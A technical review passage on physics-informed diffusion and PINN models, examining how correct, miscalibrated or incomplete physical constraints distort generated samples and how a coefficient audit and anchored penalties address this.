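The circle residual is zero at every point of the circle, so it doesn't measure how evenly the samples are spread. In the original version of the experiment, Bastek and colleagues trained a model on the penalty alone, without the denoising loss, and it converged to a single point on the circle. They then kept both terms and tried six values of c. With sample estimation, c = 0.005 lowered the residual and preserved the full circle. Larger values lowered the residual further but gathered the samples closer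 and closer to one point. A correct residual can also distort the spread if it is steeper on some parts of the circle than on others. *Characterizing and Mitigating Distributional Bias in Physics-Informed Generative Models* (Bien, Darouich and colleagues, 2026) isolates this effect.

In another variant, Bastek and colleagues replaced the real data with Gaussian noise and kept the penalty. The model still learned an approximate circle, though a less accurate one. The correct constraint supplied the shape, which the data lacked, and the noise only kept the samples from collapsing to a point. The opposite happened with the flattened arc, where the data had the right shape but the penalty overrode it.

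### Can the penalty improve likelihood?

Yeom-Song and colleagues conclude from their second proposition that penalty training worsens the model's approximation of the data likelihood. The evidence lower bound (ELBO), which the true log-likelihood cannot fall below, connects the proposition to this conclusion. With a particular weighting of the noise levels, the denoising loss equals the negative ELBO up to a constant, so a higher loss means a lower ELBO. A lower ELBO doesn't by itself prove a lower likelihood. But with unlimited data and perfect training, a model trained without a penalty reproduces the data distribution, and no other distribution has a lower expected NLL on held-out data. In this ideal case, adding a penalty therefore cannot improve the likelihood.

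Bastek and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion from experiment, that the penalty need not harm the likelihood. They trained models on 10,000 simulated flows through a porous medium and tracked the denoising loss on unseen flows. PIDM reduced the residual by about two orders of magnitude. With mean estimation, its loss on unseen flows eventually came close to that of the unpenalised model. With sample estimation, the two losses followed a similar course from the start. Both versions also overfitted less, where overfitting means fitting the training examples so closely that the model does worse on new ones. Bastek and colleagues infer that the penalty can also act as regularisation, which restrains overfitting.

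However, in *Physics-Informed Distillation of Diffusion Models for PDE-Constrained Generation*, Zhang, Wang and Zou (2025) trained a different kind of network on synthetic data for the Stokes problem, a test case from the physics of viscous fluids. Adding the PIDM penalty markedly raised the diffusion loss, even though the equation was correct. They attribute the increase to Jensen's gap.

The loss that Bastek and colleagues tracked is also an imperfect guide to likelihood. It caps the weight on low noise levels, which the likelihood bound weights far more heavily. Small errors in fine detail could therefore lower a model's likelihood without changing the tracked loss much. Their experiment supports the claim about overfitting better than the claim about likelihood.

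Even so, the theorem and the overfitting result are compatible, because the theorem describes a denoiser without errors and the experiment used one trained on limited data. A rough calculation shows how the two fit together. Suppose an unpenalised network misses the ideal radius by a random error of typical size e, and the penalty then pulls its output towards the unit circle as in the formula above. If the ideal output lies at a distance g from the circle, the pull shrinks the random error but adds a systematic one. The average squared error changes from e² to

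(e² + λ²g²)/(1 + λ)²,

which is an improvement whenever

g² < e²·(1 + 2/λ).

Yeom-Song and colleagues' proposition corresponds to e = 0, where no g above zero satisfies the inequality. For a network with e = 0.05 and a penalty of λ = 1, the pull helps when g is below about 0.087. With a correct constraint and little noise (σ = 0.1), g is 0.005 and the squared error falls from 0.0025 to 0.0006. At σ = 3, g is 0.8 and the squared error rises to 0.16. A correct constraint can therefore improve an imperfect network if it acts mainly at low noise, as Bastek and colleagues observed, but it greatly increases the error at high noise.

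If the constraint is wrong, g at low noise is the distance between a real point and the required circle. The average of g² is about 0.016 for the dented shape and 0.11 for the flattened one at α = π/2. With e = 0.05, the penalty lowers the average squared error for λ up to about 0.4 on the dented shape, but only up to about 0.05 on the flattened one. A λ between these values helps on the dented shape but harms on the flattened one. This may be why PIDM did no worse than the unsteered model on the dented shape and much worse on the flattened one, though the calculation ignores how errors build up over many sampling steps.

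More data would reduce a network's own error, which would lower its tolerance for a wrong constraint. Halving e to 0.025 lowers the limit on λ for the dent from about 0.4 to about 0.08. A penalty weight tuned on a small dataset may therefore become harmful when the dataset grows, even though the constraint is no more wrong than before.

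## Equations with a wrong coefficient, where the error can stay hidden

On the flattened circle, a larger deformation harmed the penalty-trained generator more. The effect of a wrong coefficient in a differential equation is harder to predict from the size of the error. A 50% error in one coefficient may hardly change the solutions, while a 2% error in another may reverse their sign. Even a large change in the solutions may not show up in the training loss.

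### A wave equation that hardly depends on its wave number

The Helmholtz equation describes steady waves of a single frequency, such as a constant tone in a room:

∇²u + k²u − a = 0.

Here u is the wave field, a is the source that drives it, and ∇²u is the sum of the second derivatives of u in the two directions. The wave number k is 2π divided by the wavelength. Engineers usually estimate k from sensor readings, so it can easily be slightly wrong.

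Yeom-Song and colleagues trained diffusion models on pairs of fields, u and a, on a 128 by 128 grid covering the unit square. In these data, u is zero along the edges and k is 1. They then added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the k in the constraint, and computed the samples' residuals with the correct equation. The unsteered model has a residual of 0.035 and an NLL of −21.6 bits per dimension (per value in the sample). The calculation behind the second column below is explained after the table.

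| σ | Largest change in the equation if k is too high by σ | DPS residual | SCD residual | NLL (DPS and SCD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.032 | 0.025 | −21.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.033 | 0.024 | −21.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.035 | 0.024 | −21.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 0.034 | 0.023 | −21.5 |

The residuals vary by about 0.002 to 0.005 between samples (two standard deviations), so the differences within a column don't mean much. The correct Helmholtz equation barely improves DPS, so there is little improvement to lose when the equation is wrong. But the correct equation does improve the SCD, and that improvement remains at every noise level.

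The equation itself explains why. On a square with zero edges, any field is a sum of modes of the form sin(mπx)·sin(nπy), where m and n are whole numbers from 1 upwards. Applying ∇² to a mode multiplies it by −(m²+n²)π², so the operator ∇² + k² multiplies it by

k² − (m²+n²)π².

For the lowest mode (m = n = 1), this factor is 1 − 2π² = −18.7 when k is 1, and −17.5 when k is 1.5, so the 50% error in k changes the factor by only 6.7%. The change is 2.6% for the next modes and keeps shrinking for higher ones. Setting k to 0 removes the wave term and leaves Poisson's equation, as *DiffusionPDE* (2024) notes, but even that would change the lowest factor by just 5.3%. At k = 1 the wavelength is 6.3, more than six times the width of the square, so the square is too small to contain anything resembling a wave.

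The same error can have a large effect at a different k. The lowest factor passes through zero at k = √2·π ≈ 4.44, where the square resonates. The factor is −0.38 at k = 4.4 and +0.51 at k = 4.5, so an error of 0.1, about 2% of k, would reverse the sign of the lowest mode in the solution.

We can also estimate how much real fields violate the wrong equation. A field that satisfies the equation with k = 1 has a residual of (1.5² − 1)u = 1.25u under k = 1.5. The root mean square of u is at most 1/18.7 of the source's, so this residual is at most 6.7% of the source. *DiffusionPDE*, where this test problem originated, draws its sources from a random-field formula that implies a typical size of at most about 0.15. If Yeom-Song and colleagues used the same recipe, the wrong k adds a residual of at most about 0.01 to real fields. That would be smaller than the unsteered generator's residual of 0.035,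 which the constraint is meant to reduce.

If each guidance step used a new draw of k, the errors would also partly cancel. At σ = 0.5, k² averages 1.25, which leaves an average residual of 0.25u. Yeom-Song and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of noisy gradients, which would fit repeated draws, but do not say how often they drew k.

The NLL is weaker evidence than it appears, because rounding could hide a change on the order of 3,300 bits per sample (about 0.1 bits per dimension across 32,768 values). However, the NLL is the same at σ = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, so the table shows no sign that the harm grows with the error.

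### A large residual with the correct wave number

FunDPS did far worse in the same experiment, with a residual of about 14 and an NLL of about −7.2. Yao, Mammadov and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Guided Diffusion Sampling on Function Spaces with Applications to PDEs* to reconstruct whole fields from a few measured points. Both values were practically the same at every noise level, including zero, so the error in k cannot explain the poor results.

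FunDPS guides each sample with two terms, one pulling it towards the measured values and the other towards the equation. For the Helmholtz problem, Yao and colleagues gave the measurements a weight of 10,000 or 5,000, depending on the task, and the equation a weight of 1. These weights multiply quantities with different units, so their ratio alone doesn't prove an imbalance. But Yao and colleagues found that adding the equation brought only marginal gains, and Yeom-Song and colleagues conclude that the measurements dominate the guidance at the expense of the physics.

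With the correct k, the real field satisfies both terms perfectly, so they conflict only during sampling, when a step that improves the fit to one can worsen the fit to the other. *DiffusionPDE* handles this by using the measurements alone for the first 80% of the steps, then cutting their weight tenfold and adding the equation term. With sparse measurements of both fields, adding the equation lowered the error in u from 9.3% to 0.6%. The size of this gain is uncertain, because Yao and colleagues reran the published code on related tasks and often got larger errors than *DiffusionPDE* reports.

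A field can look right and still have a residual of 14. The usual formula for ∇²u adds the four neighbouring values, subtracts four times the central value and divides by the squared grid spacing. On this grid, this formula magnifies independent errors at the grid points by a factor of about 70,000. Errors of 0.00024 per point, a few per cent of the typical size of u estimated above, would produce a residual of 14. Yao and colleagues partly blame such numerical errors for the small benefit of their equation term.

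The low likelihood is harder to interpret because the FunDPS run used a different trained network from the other methods, and because guidance towards measurements of one field should make other fields less probable even if it works perfectly.

### A lower loss for the wrong equation

*Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification* (2026) describes two effects of training on a wrong equation. The equation biases the solution towards the wrong physics, and it can conflict with the terms that fit measured data, which makes training slower or less stable. Someone might notice the error because of this conflict, but the conflict can't arise without measured data.

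A wrong coefficient can stay hidden in many physics-informed neural networks (PINNs). A PINN is a solver, not a generator; it takes a position and a time as input and returns the value of one particular solution there. Training minimises the average squared residual at points inside the region, plus the errors at the boundary and the starting time. A wrong coefficient usually defines another solvable problem with the same boundary values, and the network can learn to solve that problem instead.

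McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, trained these networks on equations with deliberately wrong coefficients. One test problem was a square cavity filled with fluid that a moving lid drags along. The coefficient is the viscosity ν = 1/Re, where Re is the Reynolds number. The correct Re was 400, but some networks were trained with 600, an error of 50%. After 25,000 training steps, the average loss was 0.00750 for the correct equation and 0.00626 for the wrong one, and each of the three networks with the wrong Re had a lower loss than any of the three with the correct Re. After 100,000 steps, the gap had widened to 0.00658 for the correct equation and 0.00399 for the wrong one.

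This is partly because a residual depends on the size of the equation's terms. Multiplying an entire equation by 2/3 would cut its squared residual to 4/9 of its former value without improving the solution. Raising Re from 400 to 600 multiplies only the viscous term by 2/3, so McShannon and Dietrich expect the squared residual of the fluid's motion to fall to between 4/9 and 1 of its former value. They measured 0.66. This scaling effect explains at most about 0.0005 of the 0.0012 gap at 25,000 steps. The boundary errors, which make up more than 80% of the loss, were also lower.

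The order reversed after further training with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses the curvature of the loss. The losses fell to 0.00025 for the correct Re and 0.00058 for the wrong one. In two of the other test problems, the cavity at Re = 100 and a drifting, spreading pulse, wrong coefficients raised the loss from the start, by a factor of up to about four. But someone who has trained only one network has no network trained with the correct coefficient to compare it with, and they can learn little from a loss of 0.006 alone.

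A wrong coefficient can be hard to detect by comparing solutions. McShannon and Dietrich also studied Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional model of a fluid that forms a steep front. Networks trained with a 50% error in the viscosity ν differed from correct networks 0.79 times as much as correct networks with different random starts differed from each other. After optimization with L-BFGS, the ratio rose to 1.49, but the two ranges of differences still overlapped.

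### Recovering the coefficient from the network

A network that has learned to solve the wrong equation contains evidence of the coefficient it learned. For Burgers' equation, the residual is

u_t + u·u_x − ν·u_xx,

where the subscripts stand for derivatives in time and space. Evaluate the finished network at many points and write the values of u_t + u·u_x as one long list A and those of u_xx as another list B. The residual for any coefficient ν is then A − νB. Its squared length is

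AᵀA − 2ν·AᵀB + ν²·BᵀB,

where AᵀB means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Setting the derivative with respect to ν to zero gives the coefficient that the network satisfies best:

ν̂ = AᵀB / BᵀB.

McShannon and Dietrich use this formula as an audit. It requires only one evaluation of the network, with no retraining or reference solution. If ν̂ is far from the documented coefficient, training probably used a different value.

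Suppose A = (2.0, 4.1, 5.9) and B = (1, 2, 3). Then AᵀB = 27.9 and BᵀB = 14, so ν̂ = 27.9/14 ≈ 1.99. If the documentation gives 1.5, the estimate is 33% above the documented value, and training probably used a value of 2.

The estimate is only as good as the network. McShannon and Dietrich therefore report a normalised residual alongside it:

ρ = |A − ν̂B|² / |A|².

ρ is the fraction of A that no choice of coefficient can explain. In the example it is 0.0003. It equals the squared sine of the angle between A and B, so it is zero when the two lists are exactly proportional. Multiplying either list by a constant leaves ρ unchanged, which removes the scaling effect that distorts the loss. In the cavity, the average ρ was never lower with the wrong Re than with the correct one. At 25,000 steps it was 0.0346 with the wrong Re and 0.0324 with the correct one, a difference well within the variation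 between networks. After L-BFGS the values were 0.0112 and 0.0026, a gap that McShannon and Dietrich attribute to poorer convergence at Re = 600. A high ρ indicates an imperfect solution, whatever the cause.

The link between ρ and the accuracy of ν̂ follows from a right-angled triangle. Let r = A − νB be the residual at the value used in training, and θ the angle between r and B. The part of r along B shifts the estimate by |r|·cos θ/|B|. The part at right angles to B is what remains after the fit, so |r|·sin θ = |A|·√ρ. Dividing one by the other gives

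relative error of ν̂ = √ρ · |cot θ| · |A|/(ν|B|).

The last factor is close to 1 when the network nearly satisfies its equation. With ρ = 0.0001, the estimate is off by 1% at θ = 45° and by 11% at θ = 5°. A leftover error that resembles the viscous term looks just like a change in viscosity, and knowing ρ does not help tell the two apart.

In the cavity at Re = 100, the audit recovered Re values of 99 to 103 for correct networks and 149 to 152 for networks documented as 100 but trained at 150. The estimate's average error was 11.9% when the lid's speed jumped at the corners, a jump that no smooth network can reproduce. Smoothing the jump reduced the error to 0.085%.

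### How small an error the audit can find

To decide when a deviation is large enough to matter, McShannon and Dietrich divide the region into 64 tiles, resample the tiles 400 times and recompute ν̂ each time. They use the spread of the results as a standard error. The audit flags a network if ν̂ lies more than 2.576 standard errors from the documented value, which should happen by chance in 1% of correct networks. They tested the rule on Burgers' equation, first after 20,000 ordinary training steps, which they call the practical budget, and again after L-BFGS.

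| Error in ν | Flagged at the practical budget | Flagged after L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 300 | 0 of 30 |
| 0.5% too high | not tested | 1 of 6 |
| 1% either way | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| 2% either way | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

At the practical budget, the audit detected every error of 2% or more. After L-BFGS, it detected two thirds of the 1% errors. Longer training made the standard errors more accurate but didn't lower the detection limit. The audit raised no false alarms on thirty correct networks, but this result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 10%. The calibration also applies to only one equation.

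The audit can find errors that have little effect on the solution. Changing ν by 5% alters the exact solution of Burgers' equation by only 0.25%, while the same relative error in the pulse's diffusion coefficient alters its exact solution by 1.5%. A network can also pass the audit and still be a bad solution. The correct cavity networks at Re = 400 deviated from published reference values by 10 to 63%.

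The audit also cannot show that the documented coefficient is correct. It compares the network with its documentation, so it detects a typing error in a configuration file or a mix-up of units between the document and the code. If the network and the documentation both use a coefficient measured with a miscalibrated instrument, the audit does not detect the error.

### The same wrong rate in two places

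McShannon and Dietrich demonstrate this limit with the Córdoba–Córdoba–Fontelos model, an equation whose solutions become infinitely steep in finite time. Close to that moment, the solution keeps the same shape while it shrinks towards a point at a rate set by a number λ. Smooth shapes exist only for isolated values of λ, and the value in this study is about 1.1808. Researchers who search for such solutions with PINNs have to find both λ and the shape.

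Here λ appears both in the equation and in the design of the network, which builds in how quickly the solution fades at large distances. When McShannon and Dietrich changed λ only in the equation, the two values no longer matched. The estimated λ landed between them, moving by about 45% of the error. The mismatch also raised ρ, roughly in proportion to the square of the error. An error of 0.2% made ρ eight times its usual value, and an error of 5% made it about 3,900 times its usual value.

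They then put the same wrong λ into both the equation and the design. With errors of up to 2%, ρ stayed within the range of correct networks and the estimate matched the wrong λ to within 0.11%, so only someone who already knew the true rate could have spotted the mistake. At 5%, ρ rose to more than five times its usual value.

In theory, even the smaller errors should leave a trace, since no smooth solution is expected at a wrong λ near the correct one. These networks were not precise enough to reveal it. Earlier searches trained a new network for each candidate λ, reached much smaller residuals and chose the λ with the smallest residual. McShannon and Dietrich didn't test whether that precision would expose a 2% error here.

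### Measuring the error on real data

The nominal level of an error is its stated size, such as 50% in k. The effective level, which is the average proxy residual of real data, is more useful. Computing it requires some real samples and the constraint to be used, but not the true constraint. For the two deformed circles, it is the average distance of the real points from the unit circle. For the Helmholtz equation with k = 1.5, it is at most about 0.01 by the estimate above, provided the real fields satisfy the correct equation.

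By the likelihood rule for exact tilting, steering can improve the likelihood only if the proxy residual of samples from the unsteered generator is above the effective level. In the Helmholtz case, the effective level is 0.01 and the unsteered residual is roughly 0.035, so steering could still improve the likelihood despite the wrong k.

If the constraint is linear in its coefficient, the audit formula can also show how much of the effective level comes from the coefficient. Compute A and B from real fields instead of a network's output, and let ν′ be the coefficient in the proxy constraint. By Pythagoras' theorem,

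|A − ν′B|² = |A − ν̂B|² + (ν′ − ν̂)²·|B|².

The first term on the right, which contains measurement noise, numerical error and missing physics, remains whatever the coefficient is. Replacing ν′ with ν̂ would remove the other term. In the example with three values and ν′ = 1.5, the wrong coefficient accounts for 3.40 of the total 3.42, so correcting it would remove nearly the whole violation. Some generators similarly estimate unknown coefficients while they sample.

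Real data may have a considerable residual even with the correct coefficient. *DiffusionPDE* describes solving for u and then multiplying it by sin(πx)·sin(πy) to force it to zero at the edges. Multiplying a finished solution this way breaks the equation, because the derivatives of the sine factors add new terms. Some of the unsteered generator's residual of 0.035 could therefore come from reproducing the data accurately, and a lower residual would then mean departing from the data. Yeom-Song and colleagues list residuals for the four methods but not for the real fields, which would settle the question. Measured data would also need smoothing first, because the grid formula magnifies errors 70,000-fold and even the slightest sensor noise would hide a residual of 0.01.

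An equation of the wrong form can also fit well. In *Wrong Operator or Blind Design?*, Fock (2026) simulated heat spreading along a rod in three modes, each with its own diffusion rate, and fitted an equation with a single rate. The predictions were off by only 1.36 times the measurement noise, yet the fitted rate differed from the nominal one by 30%. With more noise, the prediction error fell below the noise level, but the fitted rate was just as wrong. However, the fitted rate changed by 27% between successive quarters of the observation period, because the modes fade at different speeds and so their mixture changes over time. Computing ν̂ separately for different times or regions can therefore reveal an equation of the wrong form.

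This check fails if the faulty part of the equation doesn't affect the data. When Fock confined the wrong rate to a mode that the measurements could not reach, the test for a wrong equation detected nothing. The effective level can miss an error in the same way. Fields with u close to zero would satisfy the Helmholtz equation almost equally well with any moderate k, so a constraint that looks harmless on them could still distort a generator that has to produce stronger waves.

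## When the constraint is right but does not describe all of the data

Scientists collect data under a limited range of starting conditions, boundaries and materials, so the data usually cover only part of what a correct equation allows. The constraint then rules out no real sample, but its residual is also zero for states unlike any in the data. An extreme example is a field that is zero everywhere, which satisfies many correct equations exactly even if no such field occurs in the data.

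Bien and colleagues describe two ways in which a penalty on a correct residual can distort a generator. In avoidance, samples move away from states where small errors cause large residuals and gather where the same errors cause smaller ones. In leakage, samples move to states that satisfy the equation but never occur in the data. Both depend on the generator making errors, because the residual of a perfect sample is already zero.

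### When another solution is cheaper

Take a clean training sample x₀ and another state y that also satisfies the equation. Suppose the network misses its target by a random error δ that averages to zero. We can then compare outputs of the form x₀ + δ with outputs of the form y + δ. The penalised loss of an output z is

|z − x₀|² + η·|R(z)|²,

where η is the weight of the penalty relative to the denoising loss at this noise level. Around x₀, the average denoising loss is the average of |δ|². Around y, it is larger by |y − x₀|², because the cross term averages to zero. The network therefore does better around y exactly when

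η · avg(|R(x₀+δ)|² − |R(y+δ)|²) > |y − x₀|².

In words, moving pays if the weighted saving in residual exceeds the squared distance moved. For small errors, R(y+δ) is approximately J(y)δ, where the Jacobian J(y) is the matrix of derivatives of the residual at y. The condition becomes

η · avg(|J(x₀)δ|² − |J(y)δ|²) > |y − x₀|².

Nothing in it requires y to be in the data.

Suppose an error of size e produces a residual of 202e at x₀ but only 2e at y. If e is typically 0.01, the average squared residual is about 4.08 lower at y. If y is 0.3 away, the squared distance is 0.09, so the reduction in residual outweighs the distance penalty once η exceeds about 0.022. With errors ten times smaller, η would have to exceed 2.2. A more accurate network therefore reduces the risk here, whereas a wrong constraint can do more harm to a more accurate network.

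Exact tilting also makes samples avoid states where the residual is sensitive to error if the base generator is imperfect. When the generator's errors are Gaussian with standard deviation e, weighting samples by exp(−λR²) multiplies the share near a state by 1/√(1 + 2λs²e²), where s is the residual R per unit of error. With λ = 1 and e = 0.01, the share falls by two thirds where s is 202 and hardly changes where s is 2.

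Jensen's gap causes some errors, because a denoiser has to output an average for a noisy input. Limited data and training time cause others, so computing the residual on a finished sample reduces the incentive for leakage without removing it. The gap can cause leakage even in an ideal denoiser. Bien and colleagues give the example of data on a circle of latitude of a sphere, where the constraint accepts the whole sphere. If the radius is 1 and the circle lies at height 0.5, the average of all the data points is on the axis at height 0.5. With η = 0.52, the best output rises to height 0.8, which halves the residual but is farther from every data point. As η grows, the output approaches the north pole, which satisfies the constraint perfectly but is at a distance of 1 from all the data.

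### A circle inside a ten-dimensional sphere

To test the two failures, Bien and colleagues placed 20,000 points on a unit circle in the plane of the first two of ten coordinates. The residual was

R(x) = (|x|² − 1)·g(x),

with g always positive. It vanishes on the whole ten-dimensional unit sphere, of which the circle is a tiny part. The factor g has four peaks of different heights around the circle. It changes the cost of an error without changing which states are valid. The residual per unit of radial error ranges from 2 to 202, a factor of 101. In a control experiment, g was 1 everywhere.

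With the varying g, PIDM lowered the residual from 0.0091 to 0.0005 at the largest weight. The samples' sensitivity, relative to the data's, fell from 0.98 to 0.20. If this ratio compares averages, its minimum on the circle is about 0.19, so hardly any samples can have remained near the peaks. In the control, the samples stayed evenly spread even at the largest weight. Exactly the same states satisfy both versions, so the difference must come from how they penalize errors.

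The evidence for leakage is weaker. The typical distance from the plane of the data rose about tenfold, from 0.0003 to 0.0033, but this is still only a third of a percent of the circle's radius.

### Burgers' equation and fields that fade away

Burgers' equation, u_t + u·u_x − ν·u_xx = 0, gives the penalty a similar choice. A small error δ in a solution u produces the residual

δ_t + u·δ_x + u_x·δ − ν·δ_xx.

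The two middle terms grow with u and its slope, so errors raise the residual more in strong fields with steep fronts. Both terms vanish for the zero field. Bien and colleagues trained on solutions at 256 times and 512 positions. The table gives the average absolute residual, the MMD between generated and real fields, and the ratio of the generated fields' standard deviation to that of the real fields. The MMD is computed from each field's steepest slope, total variation, standard deviation and largest value.

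| Burgers generator | Residual | MMD | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| PIDM, weight 10⁻⁷ | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| PIDM, weight 10⁻⁴ | 0.22 | 1.2 | 0.16 |
| PIDM, weight 10⁻² | 0.41 | 1.4 | 0.075 |
| PIDM, weight 1 | 0.0096 | 1.2 | 0.084 |

Even the smallest steering weight halved the residual but made the fields much less like the data. At the largest weight, the residual was 26 times lower than without steering, but only because the generator produced weak, smooth fields. Because the constraint is correct here, even the true residual does not show that the fields have become less like the data.

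The rise to 0.41 in between is a different problem. The network is trained only on noisy versions of real fields, and on these a larger weight does lower the residual. During sampling, however, the networks trained with weights of 10⁻⁴ or more predict an almost constant field at the first step. Bien and colleagues suggest that the remaining steps then go wrong because the network receives inputs unlike any in its training.

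### Darcy flow and the limits of a summary

In the Darcy flow test, the generator produces the permeability K and the pressure together, with an inflow of 10 in one corner and an equal outflow in the opposite one. A small penalty lowered the residual from 6.0 to 0.28 without worsening MMD.

| Darcy generator | Residual | MMD | Forward error | Relative standard deviation of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
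| Unsteered | 6.0 | 0.054 | 0.034 | 1.1 |
| PIDM, weight 10⁻⁵ | 0.28 | 0.046 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| PIDM, weight 10⁻⁴ | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| PIDM, weight 10⁻³ | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.14 |

The forward error, however, rose from 3.4% to 19% at the weight that seemed harmless. Bien and colleagues compute this error by solving the equation numerically for each generated K and measuring how far the generated pressure is from that solution, relative to the solution's size. The error probably rose because the residual's second derivatives respond mainly to fine-grained roughness, so the penalty can remove the roughness and leave the pressure wrong over large areas. The MMD uses five summary features of pressure and permeability, none of which measures whether a pressure field matches its permeability field.

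A residual of about 0.3 also does not show that a pressure field is accurate. A flat field violates the equation only in the two corners, which contain 128 of the 4,096 grid points. Its average residual is therefore 10 × 128/4,096, or 0.31, about the same as PIDM's at the two smaller weights, but its forward error is 100%.

*Stabilizing Physics-Informed Consistency Models via Structure-Preserving Training* (Chang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a more visible collapse in another version of the problem. It studies consistency models, which jump from noise to a sample in one or two steps, using data in which permeability at each point is 3 or 12 with about equal probability. Chang and colleagues first trained a model on the data alone and then fine-tuned all its outputs with the residual. Almost all the permeability values moved to about 12, which they attribute to the smoother pressure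 fields that high permeability produces.

### A null case that still does harm

The advection equation, u_t + u_x = 0, describes a shape that travels at constant speed without changing. It is linear, so the Jacobian is the same for every field and the two residuals in the condition above cancel exactly. The condition therefore predicts no avoidance.

The penalty still damaged the samples. The unsteered generator's fields had 51% of the real data's standard deviation and an MMD of 0.28. At the largest penalty weight, PIDM's residual fell from 0.016 to 0.0009, but its fields had only 0.7% of the real standard deviation and an MMD of 0.87.

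The derivation does not capture this effect because it keeps the error δ fixed, whereas a network can shrink its whole output, including the error. If it multiplies an imperfect field by α, the residual of a linear equation without a source is also multiplied by α. Shrinking the output worsens the fit to the data, but with a large enough penalty weight, the reduction in the residual penalty outweighs this. Advection is therefore a null case for sensitivity, but the penalty can still pull the output toward the zero field.

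### Transition states, and a second suspect

Forces on molecules provide a test outside fluid mechanics. A molecule's energy depends on the positions of its atoms. Stable molecules are at local minima of this energy, and a reaction from one minimum to another passes through a saddle point called the transition state. The forces on the atoms are zero at both minima and transition states. The Hessian, the matrix of the energy's second derivatives, distinguishes them. It has exactly one negative eigenvalue at a transition state and only positive ones at a minimum, apart from the zeros for moving or rotating the whole molecule. Zero force is therefore a correct constraint for transition states, but stable molecules also satisfy it.

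Bien and colleagues trained flow-matching models on about 14,000 reactions and tested the effect of adding a penalty on forces. Quantum-chemical calculations were too slow to run during training, so they computed the forces with HIP, a neural network that approximates such calculations. The penalty reduced the share of valid transition states from 57% to 36% and raised the median energy error from 2.5 to 8.1 kcal/mol. The typical error in atomic positions hardly changed, going from 0.134 to 0.140 Å.

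They say the drop is consistent with leakage into valleys. But the median of the largest force on each structure also doubled, from 33.5 to 67.8 kcal/mol/Å. Samples that had settled at the bottom of valleys would have small forces on them, so leakage alone can't explain the result.

Another possible cause is that HIP's forces are slightly wrong, which would make this a case of a misspecified constraint. If HIP predicts a nonzero force at a real transition state, the penalty pushes the generator away from the correct structure. *Curvature-Aware Flow Matching for Molecular Structure Generation* (Darouich, Geisler and colleagues, 2026) used the same data and an unpenalised model with the same scores, but penalised the difference between HIP's forces on the generated structure and on the real one. HIP's error largely cancels in this difference when the structures are close. This penalty lowered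 the median largest force slightly, from 33.5 to 31.1.

The curvature experiments show the same pattern more directly. Comparing HIP's Hessian for the generated structure with a quantum-chemical Hessian for the real one raised the median largest force by 48%. Using HIP's Hessians for both structures lowered that force by 21% and raised the share of valid transition states to 67%. When the two structures were within 0.01 Å of each other, 92% of HIP's error cancelled.

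The two force penalties also differ in their formulas and tuning, so the comparison doesn't prove that HIP caused the drop to 36%. Comparing HIP's forces with the quantum-chemical forces on those failed structures would help to show whether it did. If HIP's forces were small and the quantum-chemical forces were large, that would mean the generator had satisfied a wrong constraint.

### Anchoring the penalty to the data

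Bien and colleagues' remedy is to measure sensitivity at the real sample instead of at the network's output. Since R(x₀) = 0, the residual of an output z near x₀ is approximately J(x₀)(z − x₀). They replace the residual penalty with

|J(x₀)(z − x₀)|² / (|J(x₀)|² + γ),

where |J(x₀)|² is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian and γ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The denominator stops the most sensitive samples from dominating training, and the penalty can never exceed the squared error |z − x₀|².

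Repeating the comparison between x₀ + δ and y + δ shows why this removes the incentive. Both outputs now face the same Jacobian, so the cost of δ cancels. The loss around y is higher by

|y − x₀|² + η·|J(x₀)(y − x₀)|² / (|J(x₀)|² + γ),

which is positive for every y other than x₀. In effect, the penalty has become a second denoising loss that gives extra weight to errors that would break the equation. A small training step that lowers it in the space of outputs can't increase the distance to the real sample.

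Burgers' equation shows how the ordinary and anchored residuals differ when a field fades. If u is an exact solution, the ordinary residual of αu has size α(1−α)·|u·u_x|, which is zero when the field has vanished (α = 0). The anchored residual, before normalisation, has size (1−α)·|u·u_x|, which is largest at α = 0. For advection, both residuals are zero at every α, so anchoring does not help. At the largest weight, the standard deviation of the anchored model's advection fields was only 0.4% of that of the real fields.

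The experiments mostly agree with the theory. On the circle in ten dimensions, the anchored samples kept at least 97% of the data's sensitivity at every weight, while the residual fell by up to 61%. On Burgers' equation, a weight of 10⁻² gave a residual of 0.23 and an MMD of 0.037, both lower than without steering. The anchored model needed a much larger weight to reach PIDM's residual of 0.11, and its MMD was then 0.44, compared with 0.57 for PIDM.

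The low MMD of 0.037, at a penalty weight of 10⁻², calls for some caution. At a weight of 10⁻³, the anchored model's MMD was 0.37, three times worse than with no penalty. The penalty is unlikely to do harm at the smaller weight and good at the larger one, so differences between training runs may account for much of both results. Bien and colleagues list a single random seed for these experiments.

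On Darcy flow, the best anchored run had a residual of 0.35, an MMD of 0.028 and a forward error of 4.7%, far below PIDM's 19% at a similar residual. The share of valid transition states rose from 57% to 60%. If the test set was a tenth of the reactions, as in Darouich et al., each rate has a sampling error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the rise is weak evidence of an improvement. The ordinary force penalty gave 36%, and that difference is far too large to be chance.

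Anchoring does not guarantee that samples satisfy the equation or preserve the data distribution. Large weights still smoothed the fronts in Burgers' equation and flattened the pressure in Darcy flow. The proof also does not cover the case where a denoiser must output the average of several possible clean samples. In the circle-of-latitude example, the best anchored output also moves up the axis. Above η = 2 it passes through the sphere and tends towards height 2, where the planes tangent to the sphere at the data points all meet. The extra computation added about 2% to training time for Burgers' equation and advection but more than doubled it for Darcy flow.

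The anchored penalty might also work with some wrong constraints, though Bien and colleagues did not test this. A wrong source strength in Darcy's law shifts the residual by a fixed amount and leaves its Jacobian unchanged. The anchored penalty would be the same as with the correct source, so the error could do no harm. But the generator would have to learn the correct source strength from the data, because the penalty does not depend on it.

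### Balancing the two objectives

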